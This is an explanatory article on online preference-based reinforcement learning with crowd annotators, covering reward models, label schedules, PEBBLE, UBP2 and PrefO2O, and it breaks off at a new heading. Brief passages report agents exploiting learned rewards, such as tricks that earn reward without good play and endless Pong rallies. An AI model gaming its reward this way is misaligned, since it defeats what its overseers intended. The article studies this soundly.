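# Online Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Crowd Feedback

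## What does it mean for an agent to ask for preferences while it trains?

In preference-based reinforcement learning, people called annotators watch two short clips of an agent's behaviour and say which is better. A neural network learns to predict their answers, and the agent trains to produce behaviour to which the network gives high scores. In the online form, the agent keeps acting throughout training, and annotators keep receiving new pairs of clips from its current behaviour. A crowd is a group of annotators whose reliability is unknown at the outset and who may not all want the same thing.

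In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly observes its environment and chooses an action using its policy, which is usually a neural network. After each step the environment also returns a number, the reward, and training adjusts the policy to make the total reward as high as possible. Somebody has to write the rule that computes the reward, and for many tasks nobody knows how. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), which scaled learning from preferences up to deep neural networks, gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. A simple formula over a robot's sensor readings will often reward behaviour that maximises the formula but isn't what anybody wanted. But a person who could neither write the formula nor steer the robot can still tell a good attempt from a bad one.

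### Pong with the score hidden

Pong, the Atari table-tennis game, is a convenient running example because it does have a score. Researchers can hide the score from the agent, train on comparisons alone, and check afterwards how well the agent plays. (In the 2017 experiments they painted the score area of the screen black, so that the network could not simply read it.)

The environment here is the game. The observation is the last four frames of the screen, and the actions move the paddle. A segment is a short stretch of play, 25 steps or about 1.7 seconds in those experiments. A query is a question about which of two segments is better, and the answer (first, second or tie) is a preference label. A separate network, the reward model, takes the same four frames as the policy and outputs one number per step. The policy trains on those numbers as if they were rewards from the game.

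If annotators keep preferring clips in which the ball gets past the opponent, the reward model learns to give similar frames high rewards, and the policy shifts towards play that leads to them, even though the annotators never label points or paddles.

### From answers to rewards

An annotator judges whole clips, while the policy needs a number at every step. The usual bridge between the two is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and estimates scores from paired comparisons. Write $R_A$ for the sum of the rewards that the reward model gives to the steps of segment A, and $R_B$ for the same sum over B. The probability that the annotator prefers A is then a logistic function of the difference:

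$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A}+e^{R_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_A-R_B)}}$$

Similarly, the gap in Elo points between two chess players gives an estimate of how likely the stronger one is to win.

Suppose the paddle returns a hard shot in segment A and makes a clumsier return in segment B, and the current reward model's predicted rewards add up to 2.0 for A and 1.0 for B. The difference is 1.0, so the predicted probability that the annotator picks A is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or 0.731. Equal sums would give 0.5, and a difference of 3.0 would give 0.953.

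Training compares such predictions with the answers by means of the cross-entropy loss,

$$L = -\left[\mu_A \log P(A \succ B) + \mu_B \log P(B \succ A)\right]$$

where $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ are 1 and 0 if the annotator chose A, 0 and 1 if she chose B, and one half each for a tie. If she chose A, the loss in the example is $-\log 0.731$, about 0.313. If she chose B it is 1.313. Lowering the loss after an answer of A pushes the reward of every step in A up and that of every step in B down, all by the same amount, because the label carries no information about which moment decided the matter. Only when similar steps turn up in many winning and losing clips can the model sort out which of them counted.

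People also press the wrong key, even when the choice is obvious. The 2017 system therefore assumed a 10% chance that any answer is random. Half of the random answers are A, so the prediction becomes $0.9 \times 0.731 + 0.05 = 0.708$, and the loss for an answer of A rises slightly to about 0.345. This assumption matters most when the model is confident. With sums that differ by 10, a single mistaken answer would produce a loss of about 10.0 under the plain formula, as much as thirty ordinary answers in the example above. Under the 10% assumption, the loss cannot exceed about 3.0.

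Whether people really judge clips by summed reward is another question. Take two clips of Pong in which nobody scores. In the first the paddle meets the ball; the second stops just as the ball heads for a corner that the paddle cannot reach. Under the game's own scoring both sums are zero, so the formula predicts a coin toss, and nearly everyone would pick the first clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, call the sum a segment's partial return and propose that people respond to its regret, the amount by which the segment falls short of the best possible play. Where actions have predictable results,

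$$\text{regret} = V^*(\text{start}) - \left[R + V^*(\text{end})\right]$$

with $V^*$ the total reward that perfect play would still collect from a given position. If both Pong clips start from positions worth 0.8, and the first ends at 0.8 and the second at −0.4, their regrets are 0 and 1.2, and the same logistic function now gives the first clip a probability of 0.77.

Knox and colleagues gathered human preferences in a small grid world and found that regret predicted them better than partial return did and led to policies that better matched people's wishes. But the regret model assumes that annotators recognise good play, which is less likely where they lack expertise, and it needs an estimate of perfect play for every new version of the reward. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) still describes partial return as the most common choice, and gives its simplicity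 as one reason.

The mismatch can help. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* reports that in the racing game Enduro, annotators tended to favour any progress towards passing other cars, and the agent trained on their answers beat the same algorithm trained on the game's own score. If people judge a clip by its prospects but the reward model is fitted as if they were summing its rewards, the learned reward will include some of those prospects. An agent that rarely succeeds by chance can learn faster from that reward.

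### What the answers leave open

Comparisons between segments of equal length can't determine the reward's offset, a constant added at every step. In Pong, for example, adding 5 to every step's reward raises the total for each 25-step segment by 125, which leaves the difference between any two segments and every predicted answer unchanged. The offset is harmless if every episode lasts equally long, because it changes every policy's total reward by the same amount. It matters if the agent's play affects when an episode ends. In a game that stops at a fixed number of points, a positive offset rewards the agent for prolonging rallies, and a negative one encourages it to lose quickly.

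The scale of the reward can be recovered from comparisons only if annotators sometimes err. If they always chose the segment with the higher sum of rewards, doubling every reward would change none of their answers, so no number of answers could reveal the scale. If they err as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, they choose the segment with the higher sum 73.1% of the time when the sums differ by 1.0 and 88.1% of the time when they differ by 2.0, so with enough repetitions the size of the difference can be estimated from the frequencies. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves that these noisy comparisons leave less of the reward undetermined than noiseless ones do. With unlimited data and comparisons between segments of every length, even the offset can be determined.

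Perfectly consistent answers would show that winning a point is better than keeping the rally going, which is better than losing the point. They would not show whether to try a shot that wins the point half the time and loses it otherwise, because that depends on how much better each outcome is than the next.

Skalse and colleagues also warn that the result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on infinite data. Knox and colleagues mention in a footnote that the data determine only the product of the reward's scale and the annotator's steadiness, not either one separately. An annotator who agrees with the model 88.1% of the time may be seeing a reward difference of 2.0 with ordinary care, or a difference of 1.0 with twice the care. In practice, engineers set the scale by hand. The 2017 system shifted its learned rewards to an average of zero and, for Atari games, gave them a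 standard deviation of 0.05.

### Comparing and scoring

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) used comparisons between clips rather than individual scores. Giving each clip of Pong a mark out of ten seems to provide more information for the same effort, but the study found that it was much easier for people to be consistent when comparing clips, especially with simulated robots.

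Better-controlled evidence comes from outside reinforcement learning. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) reports seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, with 100 people in each. The researchers randomly assigned each participant either to give a number for each item or to say which of two items had the larger number. They then ordered the numbers to turn them into comparisons, and counted the errors in both sets. For the two tasks without a correct answer, they counted disagreements between participants.

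Direct comparison produced fewer errors on all seven tasks, but the margins varied widely. People who compared the distances between pairs of cities erred 17% of the time, against 46% for answers derived from estimated distances. The error rates for areas of circles were 6% and 18%, while those for advertising taglines were nearly equal, at 29% and 31%. Comparing was also faster on every task; the median time for the spelling task was 144 seconds instead of 525. Shah and colleagues suggest that people do not compare items by mentally scoring each one and subtracting. Scores also vary with personal habits, since some people mark generously, and they drift over time. Drift would be a particular problem in online training because the agent improves during labelling, so a rally that scored seven out of ten in the morning may look like a four by the afternoon.

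However, a comparison yields one bit, while a score between 0 and 100 yields much more. The analysis by Shah and colleagues favours comparisons only when their error is low enough to make up for this, and they advise first measuring the error of both methods on a small sample with known answers. None of their tasks involved watching an agent act, either.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* tested whether a network learns more easily from preferences or from exact reward totals, using a program that knew the true reward in place of people. Preferences worked much better on the simulated robots, where the size of rewards varies a lot, but neither was consistently better on Atari games. So for Pong, the main reason to ask for comparisons is that people find them easier to give than scores.

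### Fresh behaviour and fresh labels

The word "online" covers two conditions. The agent keeps producing new behaviour by acting in its environment during training, and annotators keep providing new labels. *Crowd-PrefRL* (Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern, 2024) requires both, defining the online setting as one where the algorithm has access to the environment and can draw new pairs for the crowd to label throughout training.

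Either can also occur without the other. One test in the 2017 paper used only labels collected at the start of training, while the agent kept playing. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023) does the reverse. Its method picks informative pairs one after another from an archive of recorded behaviour for a person to compare, and trains a policy without any further contact with the environment.

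| Behaviour | Labels | What this looks like in Pong | Where it occurs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fresh | Fresh | The agent keeps playing, and annotators keep judging clips of its latest games | Chhan and colleagues; the main system in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* |
| Fresh | Old | The agent keeps playing, but its reward comes from judgements of its first, clumsy games | The "no online queries" test in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* |
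| Fixed | New | Nobody plays any more; annotators answer new queries about recorded games | Shin and colleagues |
| Fixed | Old | Recordings and answers are both closed, and only computation remains | Earlier multi-annotator methods that Chhan and colleagues set against their own |

The literature uses "offline" for several of these rows. The 2017 paper describes its test with early labels as offline training of the reward predictor, even though the agent keeps playing throughout. Shin and colleagues use "offline" to mean that the agent never plays, although a person still answers queries. A result about one setting does not apply to the other, because the two fail for different reasons.

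When the agent generates new behaviour but the labels are fixed, the problem is distribution shift. As the policy changes, the agent meets situations that no annotator has judged, and a frozen reward model (one that gets no further labels) has to extrapolate to them. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that learned to avoid losing points but not to score them. When the behaviour is fixed but new labels arrive, annotators can correct any mistake about what is in the archive, but they cannot judge behaviour that nobody recorded. Training can still produce some unrecorded behaviour by stitching recorded pieces together. Shin and colleagues had an archive of a simulated robot moving between random points in a maze. The archive contained no complete lap, yet from a small number of preferences they obtained a policy that circled the maze counter-clockwise. Chhan and colleagues caution that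 when both behaviour and labels are fixed, the learned reward may be good only for the kinds of behaviour in the data.

Fresh labels on fresh behaviour may repair the most, but collecting new behaviour is not always practical. Pong is easy to run and safe, but a physical robot that tries out half-trained policies can break things, and a simulator accurate enough to replace it may not exist. Shin and colleagues give these reasons for working from recordings.

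Periodic collection lies between the extremes. Annotators label a large batch of clips, the policy trains against the resulting reward model for a while, and then annotators label another batch from the new policy. The reward model stays fixed during each round and is updated between rounds. One round is equivalent to the second row of the table and very many small rounds to the first, so the important variable is how far the policy moves before the next labels arrive.

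### Before deep networks

The idea developed in robotics, with much smaller models. In *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2011), a robot demonstrates a policy and an expert ranks it against others. The robot uses the rankings to estimate how good any policy is, then uses that estimate to build new candidates. *Preference-Based Policy Iteration* (2011) also brought preference learning into reinforcement learning, but ranked the actions available in a given state. *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) chose each new demonstration for its expected usefulness and asked the expert only whether it beat the best one so far. On a toy driving problem and a simulated cancer treatment, it needed about 15 demonstrations to match a method that started from an expert's own demonstration, though a program made the comparisons in place of a human expert. *A Bayesian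 Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, 2012) replaced whole demonstrations with pairs of short clips from the same starting state, on the view that people find these easier to judge. It also used a simulated expert. In its version of the driving problem, 50 well-chosen queries worked as well as more than 500 random ones, but the choice of queries made little difference for balancing a bicycle. The 2017 system kept the short clips but let them begin anywhere, replaced hand-made features with deep networks, and used paid contractors to answer its queries. It gathered roughly a hundred times as many comparisons as the work by Akrour and colleagues, with less than ten times the human effort.

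### Several annotators

Those contractors were already a kind of crowd, but the reward model was trained as if one person had given all the answers. On most Atari games, human labels worked as well as simulated ones or slightly worse, and often only matched the results of 40% fewer simulated labels. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* lists possible causes, including inconsistency between contractors who labelled the same run.

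In Chhan and colleagues' method, several annotators answer each query, and the system records who gave which answer. The annotators' reliability is unknown beforehand and can vary widely. An earlier study that they cite found human error rates between 12% and 37%. A simple majority vote ignores these differences. If three annotators err independently 10%, 40% and 40% of the time, their majority is wrong in 20.8% of cases, about twice as often as the best annotator alone. Chhan and colleagues instead estimate each annotator's reliability from the pattern of agreement across many queries, without needing to know the correct answers.

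Annotators may also disagree because they want different things. One watches Pong to see the agent win, and another likes long rallies. The second annotator is not making mistakes, so averaging her answers with the rest will not recover a preference they all share. Unlike a careless annotator, she departs from the majority in the same direction on the same kind of clip, but this is visible only if several people answered the same queries and the dataset records who gave each answer. Many public preference datasets lack one or the other. Chhan and colleagues also have to assume that a majority of the crowd has a common goal in mind, since otherwise there would be no single reward to infer from the answers.

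Online collection adds a timing problem. The 2017 contractors answered at uneven rates while the agent kept learning, so their labels could cluster on whatever the agent was doing when most contractors were working.

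## How does the training loop work, step by step?

The contractors' uneven pace mattered because nothing in the 2017 system waits for an answer. While people compare clips, the agent goes on playing and the reward model goes on training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* divides the work among three processes that run side by side:

1. The policy acts and trains on the rewards that the current reward model predicts.
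2. The system sends pairs of segments from the agent's latest behaviour to a person, who can also answer "can't tell", in which case the system discards the pair.
3. The reward model trains on the answers collected so far, and the updated version goes back to the agent.

Suppose the Pong agent discovers that it can return the ball with the edge of the paddle. At first, the reward for this stroke is whatever the reward model happens to extrapolate. Then some clips of the stroke appear in queries, a contractor prefers them, and the reward model gradually raises its predictions for similar frames. The policy gets a higher reward for repeating the stroke only after those predictions rise. By then the agent may already play differently, so each label is based on clips from a slightly earlier version of it.

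### Fitting the reward model

The system's reward model is an ensemble of three networks, called predictors. Each trains on its own random sample of the collected answers, so the three differ somewhat. The system uses their disagreement to choose which pairs to send out, and the average of their outputs as the reward.

Each predictor has its own arbitrary offset and scale, so the system normalises each one to an average of zero and the same spread before averaging their outputs. Suppose the first predictor's outputs average 4 with a standard deviation of 2, and it gives a certain frame 6. The second averages −1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and gives the frame −0.5. The third averages 0 with a standard deviation of 10, and gives the frame −5. The raw average is 0.17, and the third predictor has most of the influence on it because its scale is the largest. After normalisation, the three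 outputs are 1, 1 and −0.5, and their average of 0.5 rates the frame as clearly better than usual.

The predictors can overfit because they train repeatedly on a small set of labels. In the Atari runs, the reward model processed about one label for every ten steps of play. Over 50 million steps, that is about five million labels drawn from at most 5,500 answers, so each answer was used about 900 times. To limit overfitting, the system holds back about 37% of the data from each predictor as a test set and adjusts a penalty on large network weights to keep the test loss between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss.

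### The first labels and the last 3,000

The policy needs a reward model to learn from, so the first comparisons use clips of an untrained policy. For Atari, the 2017 system collects 500 of these comparisons and trains the reward model on them for 200 epochs (passes through the data) before the policy starts learning. Otherwise, the policy might irreversibly learn bad behaviour from a reward model that is still close to random. On the simulated robots, a quarter of all comparisons come from an untrained policy, or 175 out of 700.

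After that, the number of queries people answer per step falls by about half each time the number of elapsed steps doubles. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* calls this label annealing and describes it as a way to balance having a good predictor from the start with adapting it to new states the agent reaches. With real contractors, the researchers could follow this schedule only approximately.

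The Atari reward model also trains only on the last 3,000 labels. By the end of a run with 5,500 labels, it has dropped the oldest 2,500, including all 500 comparisons of untrained play. This gives new labels more weight, since 100 of them make up 3.3% of a 3,000-label buffer but only 1.8% of all 5,500. However, if a good Pong agent hardly ever misses an easy ball, recent clips will contain few such misses, and the reward model could forget some of what it learned about them from the early labels.

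Many simulated tasks end an episode when the robot falls over or the player dies, which gives the agent information about the task even when the reward is hidden. The researchers therefore removed these endings. In the robot tasks, they replaced them with a penalty, which the agent had to learn from preferences like the rest of the reward.

### What 700, 5,500 and 900 answers achieved

With 700 labels, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward across eight simulated robot tasks, though training was less stable. Human labels were between half as efficient and equally efficient as a simulated annotator's, except on Ant, a four-legged robot, where they were clearly better. This was apparently because the instructions asked people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, which helped it learn to walk.

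The seven Atari games were harder. The researchers collected 5,500 human labels per game, covering 275,000 steps of play, or about 0.55% of a 50-million-step run. On Pong and BeamRider, 3,300 simulated labels were enough to match or nearly match ordinary reinforcement learning. The agent reached that level more slowly on Seaquest and Qbert, and on Space Invaders and Breakout it improved a lot but never caught up. With human labels, it failed to get past the first level of Qbert, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing.

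Each result with human labels comes from a single run, while the results with simulated labels are averages of five runs on the robot tasks and three on Atari. For two of the robot tasks, one of the researchers supplied the labels instead of a contractor. Reinforcement learning results often vary from run to run, so small differences between human and simulated labels on any one task mean little. The evidence that people's answers can train deep networks at all is much stronger, because they did so on most of the fifteen tasks.

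The researchers also taught behaviours for which no reward function existed. A simulated one-legged robot called Hopper learned to do a backflip, land upright and repeat from 900 queries, which took less than an hour to answer. A two-legged robot learned to move forward on one leg from 800 queries. A car in Enduro learned from about 1,300 queries to stay level with other cars for much of the time, although changes in the background interfered with this. The researchers answered these queries themselves and could judge the results only by watching them.

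### Why a changing reward troubles the learner

Reinforcement learning algorithms usually assume a fixed reward function. In the online loop, each update to the reward model changes that function, so the reward is non-stationary.

The trouble is greatest for algorithms that learn from stored experience. Such an algorithm keeps a replay buffer, a large memory of past steps, and trains a value network to estimate how much reward still lies ahead after each action. For a step with reward $r$ that leads to a new situation $s'$, the network learns to output

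$$\text{target} = r + \gamma V(s')$$

where $V(s')$ is the current estimate of the reward still to come from $s'$, and $\gamma$ is a discount slightly below 1.

Suppose an early reward model gave 0.4 to every step on which the Pong paddle stayed in the middle, but after more labels the reward model gives 0. The replay buffer now holds a thousand such steps with a reward of 0.4 and a thousand with a reward of 0. A value network fitted to all of them will learn from an average reward of 0.2 instead of the current 0. These errors build up because each estimate becomes part of the target for the step before it. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an error of 0.2 on every step adds up to $0.2/(1-0.99) = 20$, so the network would overestimate the value of staying in the middle forever by 20 points under the current reward.

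Exploration also suffers, because a policy that has learned to strongly favour certain actions under an old reward seldom tries the ones a new reward favours. For the simulated robots, the 2017 system used an algorithm called TRPO, which limits how far the policy can move in one update and relies on that limit to keep the policy exploring. This may not be enough when the reward changes, so the researchers adjusted TRPO's entropy bonus, a small extra reward for acting less predictably. They left all its other settings at their usual values.

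Their main remedy was to use on-policy algorithms, A2C for Atari and TRPO for the robots. For each update, these take behaviour that the current policy has just produced, score it with the current reward model, and then discard it, so no outdated rewards are stored. (A2C's value network has to catch up after each change in the reward model, but it does so on fresh rewards.) The drawback is that the agent needs far more steps of play to learn the same thing, which takes more computation and may also require more human labels.

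### Recomputing old rewards

The alternative is to keep the old experience and replace its rewards. The recorded steps of an old game of Pong remain accurate when the reward model changes, and the model can rescore them at any time without asking a person again.

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, did this with DQN, an algorithm that learns from a replay buffer. Their buffer stores up to a million steps of the agent's play without rewards. Whenever the learner draws a batch of steps, the current reward model computes their rewards. Training consists of 500 iterations of 100,000 steps each. The reward model trains only between iterations, so the learner's target changes less often.

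Most of their experiments added demonstrations by a human expert, but they also trained agents on preferences alone and compared the scores with those of the 2017 system.

| Game | DQN, 6,800 labels | DQN, 3,400 labels | 2017 system, 5,500 labels | 2017 system, 3,300 labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BeamRider | 3,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Breakout | 100 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Enduro | 1,600 | 1,400 | 0 | 0 |
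| Pong | 19 | 19 | 20 | 20 |
| Qbert | 5,800 | 7,800 | 13,000 | 5,000 |
| Seaquest | 1,000 | 800 | 1,200 | 800 |

Ibarz and colleagues conclude that reward learning works about equally well with either kind of algorithm. The table supports this only in that neither is better overall. Reusing stored experience with recomputed rewards clearly works, but on these games it didn't reliably produce better results from the same number of labels. Some of the differences also have little to do with how the algorithms handle a changing reward. The on-policy algorithm does poorly on Enduro even with the true score, because it rarely passes another car by chance.

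### PEBBLE

The case for reusing experience is stronger on simulated robots. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) combines preference learning with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm for continuous movements that learns from a replay buffer. Each time the reward model has trained on a new batch of answers, the system overwrites every reward in the buffer with the updated model's prediction. The learner then continues as if the current reward had always applied. Its value network's estimates still reflect the old rewards at first, but further training adjusts them to the new ones.

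PEBBLE also changes how training begins. A randomly initialised robot mostly twitches, and two clips of twitching give an annotator little to choose between. So before anybody answers a query, the agent spends 10,000 steps exploring for its own sake. It receives an intrinsic reward, computed without any human input, for reaching states that differ from those it has already visited:

$$r^{\text{int}}(s) = \log \lVert s - s^{k} \rVert$$

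Here $s^{k}$ is the $k$-th nearest neighbour of $s$ among the stored states. A state whose $k$-th neighbour is at distance 1 gets a reward of 0, while one in a crowded region, with that neighbour at 0.1, gets −2.3. The system also divides the result by a running estimate of its standard deviation. An agent that maximises this reward tries many postures and movements, so the first queries can compare distinct behaviours.

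After the first answers arrive, the system replaces the intrinsic rewards in the buffer with learned ones, so it can use all the experience from the exploration phase to train for the actual task. An on-policy learner can also start from the policy learned during exploration, but it can't reuse that experience.

The full procedure is then:

1. Explore with the intrinsic reward and store everything.
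2. Collect a batch of preference labels on pairs of segments.
3. Train the reward model on all the labels so far.
4. Overwrite the rewards in the replay buffer.
5. Let the agent act and train on the buffer for a set number of iterations, then go back to step 2.

Lee and colleagues compared PEBBLE with Preference PPO, their version of the 2017 system with a newer on-policy algorithm. On three walking and running tasks, they gave PEBBLE 400, 700 or 1,400 simulated labels and Preference PPO 1,400 or 2,100. With 1,400 labels, PEBBLE matched the performance of SAC trained on the true reward. Preference PPO failed to match PPO trained on the true reward, even with 2,100 labels. On six tasks with a simulated robot arm, PEBBLE again matched SAC and did better than Preference PPO on every task.

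PEBBLE differs from Preference PPO in its exploration phase, its learning algorithm and its method of choosing queries, so comparing the two can't show which change helped. In a separate test on a four-legged robot with 1,400 labels, recomputing the rewards brought a large improvement, and the exploration phase further improved both learning speed and final performance. The exploration phase also helped Preference PPO on two of the three walking and running tasks, so its benefit doesn't depend on a replay buffer.

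All of these comparisons used a simulated annotator that never made a mistake. The researchers also taught some behaviours themselves, with at most an hour of human time for each. They needed 50 queries to make a cart swing up a pole, 200 to make the four-legged robot wave a front leg, and 50 for a backflip by a Hopper. The earlier backflip took 900 queries, but nobody ran the two systems side by side on that task or measured the quality of the flips on a common scale, so these counts don't establish an eighteen-fold saving. In another demonstration, a walking robot trained on the benchmark's own reward got the maximum score using only one leg, but it walked on both after 200 human answers.

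### When to spend the labels

A fixed budget of labels can go mostly to the beginning of training or mostly to the end. Ibarz and colleagues give enough detail to work out one schedule exactly. Annotators first label 500 pairs from the initial policy. A further 6,300 labels follow over 50 million steps, at a rate roughly proportional to

$$\frac{5\text{M}}{T+5\text{M}}$$

where $T$ is the number of steps so far and M stands for a million. The rate falls to half its initial value after 5 million steps and to one eleventh by the end. Adding up the rate from the start gives the number of labels collected by step $T$, apart from the first 500:

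$$N(T) = 6300 \times \frac{\ln(1 + T/5\text{M})}{\ln 11}$$

The denominator makes the total 6,300 when $T$ is 50 million. For the first 5 million steps, the formula gives $6300 \times 0.693/2.398$, or about 1,820.

| Stage of training | Labels | Labels per 100,000 steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before it starts | 500 | |
| 0 to 5M steps | 1,820 | 36 |
| 5M to 10M | 1,070 | 21 |
| 10M to 25M | 1,820 | 12 |
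| 25M to 45M | 1,340 | 7 |
| 45M to 50M | 250 | 5 |

At a constant rate, every 5 million steps, or a tenth of training, would get 630 labels. Under this schedule, the first 5 million steps get almost three times that number and the last 5 million get well under half that number. Including the initial 500, about a third of all labels concern the agent's first 5 million steps.

Early labels guide the policy. Until the reward model can distinguish a returned ball from a missed one, more play mostly repeats the same mistakes, and a policy trained on a bad reward may be hard to correct. But early labels can only cover what the agent does early in training. On the hardest exploration games, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, agents that learned from preferences alone made no progress, however many labels they got. When rewards are this rare, neither clip is better in most pairs. Demonstrations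 helped the agent reach situations where clips were worth comparing, and in the experiments by Ibarz and colleagues they typically halved the human time needed to reach a given performance. PEBBLE's exploration phase addresses the same problem without an expert.

Labels collected late in training cover situations that did not exist earlier. For example, annotators cannot compare two well-placed shots in Pong until the agent can place a shot. Late labels also let annotators mark down a trick that earns learned reward without good play, once the trick is common enough to show up in clips. Each late label usually changes the reward model less, since the model already gets the basic distinctions right, which is a reasonable argument for requesting labels less often as training continues.

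It is less clear that the rate should fall in exactly this way. Ibarz and colleagues also tried schedules with a half, a quarter and a sixth of the labels, but they reduced every stage in proportion, so these experiments test the number of labels, not their timing. The 2017 experiments included removing later queries altogether, which gave poor results, but did not include a constant rate. How old labels are treated also matters. Ibarz and colleagues kept every label and drew training batches uniformly from all of them, so the last 250 made up 3.7% of the data. If they had kept only the latest 3,000, those 250 would have made up 8.3%.

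Labels also arrived less often from real people than the formula suggests. A simulated annotator provided labels after every iteration, while human annotators labelled clips about every six hours, or every 12 iterations, during which the agent took 1.2 million steps. A whole run had about 42 rounds of labelling, with about 570 answers in the first round and 60 in the last. This schedule falls somewhere between online and periodic collection.

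### Planning to learn more

In the systems described so far, the agent acts to earn reward, and the annotators judge whatever it does. *UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent choose its actions partly for what the system will learn from them.

UBP2 is model-based, which means that the agent also learns a dynamics model, a network that predicts what each action will do. Before every action, it simulates many possible sequences of actions with this model and executes only the first action of the best one. It then plans again from the new situation. The score of a plan with $H$ steps is

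$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t\left(\hat r_t + \lambda_r\sigma^r_t + \lambda_d\sigma^d_t\right) + \gamma^H\left(\hat q_H + \lambda_q\sigma^q_H\right)$$

where $\hat r_t$ is the predicted reward at step $t$ and $\hat q_H$ the estimated reward after the plan ends. The three $\sigma$ terms measure how uncertain the system is about the reward, the dynamics and the value estimate. It gets them from ensembles, much as the 2017 system compared its three predictors, and adjusts the weights $\lambda$ during training.

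If all the weights are 1, a plan with a predicted total of 10 and an uncertainty of 1 scores 11, while a plan with a predicted total of 9 and an uncertainty of 3 scores 12, so the agent chooses the second. Either the plan turns out well or the agent gathers experience where its models were weak, and annotators may get clips of behaviour that the reward model could not yet score reliably. When the label budget runs out, the agent stops planning and switches to a policy that it has been training in the background.

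The agent starts with no recorded behaviour and no pretrained models. The 2017 system and PEBBLE did too, but they did not learn a dynamics model. Nabail and colleagues believe theirs is the first model-based preference method to start this way, since earlier ones relied on demonstrations or a pretrained dynamics model.

They tested it on ten robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, with one million training steps on each. Its success rate, averaged over all of training, was 76.1%, compared with 61.6% for MRN and 60.8% for RUNE, two earlier methods without a dynamics model. The average includes the early stages, so it reflects how fast a method learns as well as how well it performs at the end. The gap was widest on opening a drawer, at 77.7% against 38.1% for MRN and 35.9% for RUNE. Both earlier methods did slightly better on pressing the button of a coffee machine.

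Planning alone explains little of this. A version of the system that plans but ignores uncertainty averaged 62.6%, about the same as the earlier methods. Removing only the uncertainty about the reward barely changed the average (75.5%), while removing only the uncertainty about the dynamics lowered it more (69.8%). On these tasks, exploring to learn how the environment responds seems to have been more useful than exploring to learn the reward. These partial versions had five runs per task, so small differences are weak evidence. All the labels came from a program that knew the true reward, and the researchers tuned the length of the plans separately for each task, which would be harder without a true reward to measure success.

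### Reusing answers from other tasks

*PrefO2O* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is designed to avoid collecting human labels for a new task, rather than to get more use from each label. People compare recorded behaviour on one or more source tasks, giving 100 answers per task. The agent then trains online on a different task without human answers about it. In the terms of the earlier table, this combines fresh behaviour with old human labels, but the system also produces artificial labels for the fresh behaviour.

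In the offline phase, the system learns to represent each segment as a short list of numbers, and each pair of segments as the difference between its two lists. Training encourages pairs from different tasks to occupy the same region of this space while preserving which segment people preferred. A reward model trains on the same representation. The online phase runs PEBBLE's loop, starting from this reward model. For each new pair, the system uses a matching technique called optimal transport to find labelled source pairs that play a similar role in the space, then labels the new pair by a vote among their labels.

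Suppose a new pair matches three source pairs with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and people preferred the first segment in the first two pairs and the second segment in the third. The first segment gets 0.8 of the vote. The system multiplies this by a measure of how familiar the new pair looks, $e^{-D/\bar D}$, where $D$ is the error in reconstructing the pair from its compressed form and $\bar D$ is the average error on the source data. If the error is average, this factor is 0.37 and the label's training weight is about 0.29. At twice the average error, the weight drops to 0.11. The system also starts with mostly familiar pairs and adds less familiar ones as training proceeds.

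Wang and colleagues report that PrefO2O matched or exceeded agents trained with perfect labels or with the true reward, on tasks from three benchmarks with five runs each. When the source tasks used a different robot, performance fell by only 5 to 15 percentage points. But the comparison is uneven because PrefO2O started from a pretrained reward model and representation, while the agents with perfect information started from scratch. Wang and colleagues give this as one reason PrefO2O sometimes did better. The perfect labels also came from a program rather than people. The only rival that received human answers about the new task got 100 and performed poorly, but it was designed for far more source data.

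The method assumes that people's preferences share a structure across related tasks, such as a liking for efficient movements and a steady grip. This assumption is plausible for robot arms that push, press and open things, but much less safe when a new task reverses an old preference. For example, someone who wanted Hopper to run forward in one task may want a backflip in the next, and without new human answers, the loop has no direct way to detect the change.

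## What happens to the learned reward when the labels stop?

In two experiments on Atari games, agents trained on reward models that no longer received labels did well by the learned reward but badly by the game's own score. In 2017, researchers collected all the labels at the start, before the agent had learned to play. A year later, Ibarz and colleagues kept labelling throughout a successful training run, then froze the reward model and trained a new agent on it. The two reward models failed for different reasons.

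### All the labels at the start

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* reports tests that each removed one part of the system. In the "no online queries" test, a simulated annotator answered every query at the beginning of training, so the clips came from an agent that could barely play.

The main difference was when the labels arrived. The number of labels stayed roughly the same, at 5,500 for each Atari game, though an appendix gives 5,000 for "pretraining", which probably refers to this test. Having 500 fewer labels is unlikely to explain much in Pong, where the full system needed only 3,300.

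The reward models trained this way performed poorly. The researchers say that, because of distribution shift, the early labels capture only part of the true reward, and that maximising this part can lead to bizarre behaviour. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned only to avoid losing points, and it could then keep up extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events. Three runs per game are too few to estimate how often this would happen.

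### Why a Pong agent might stop trying to score

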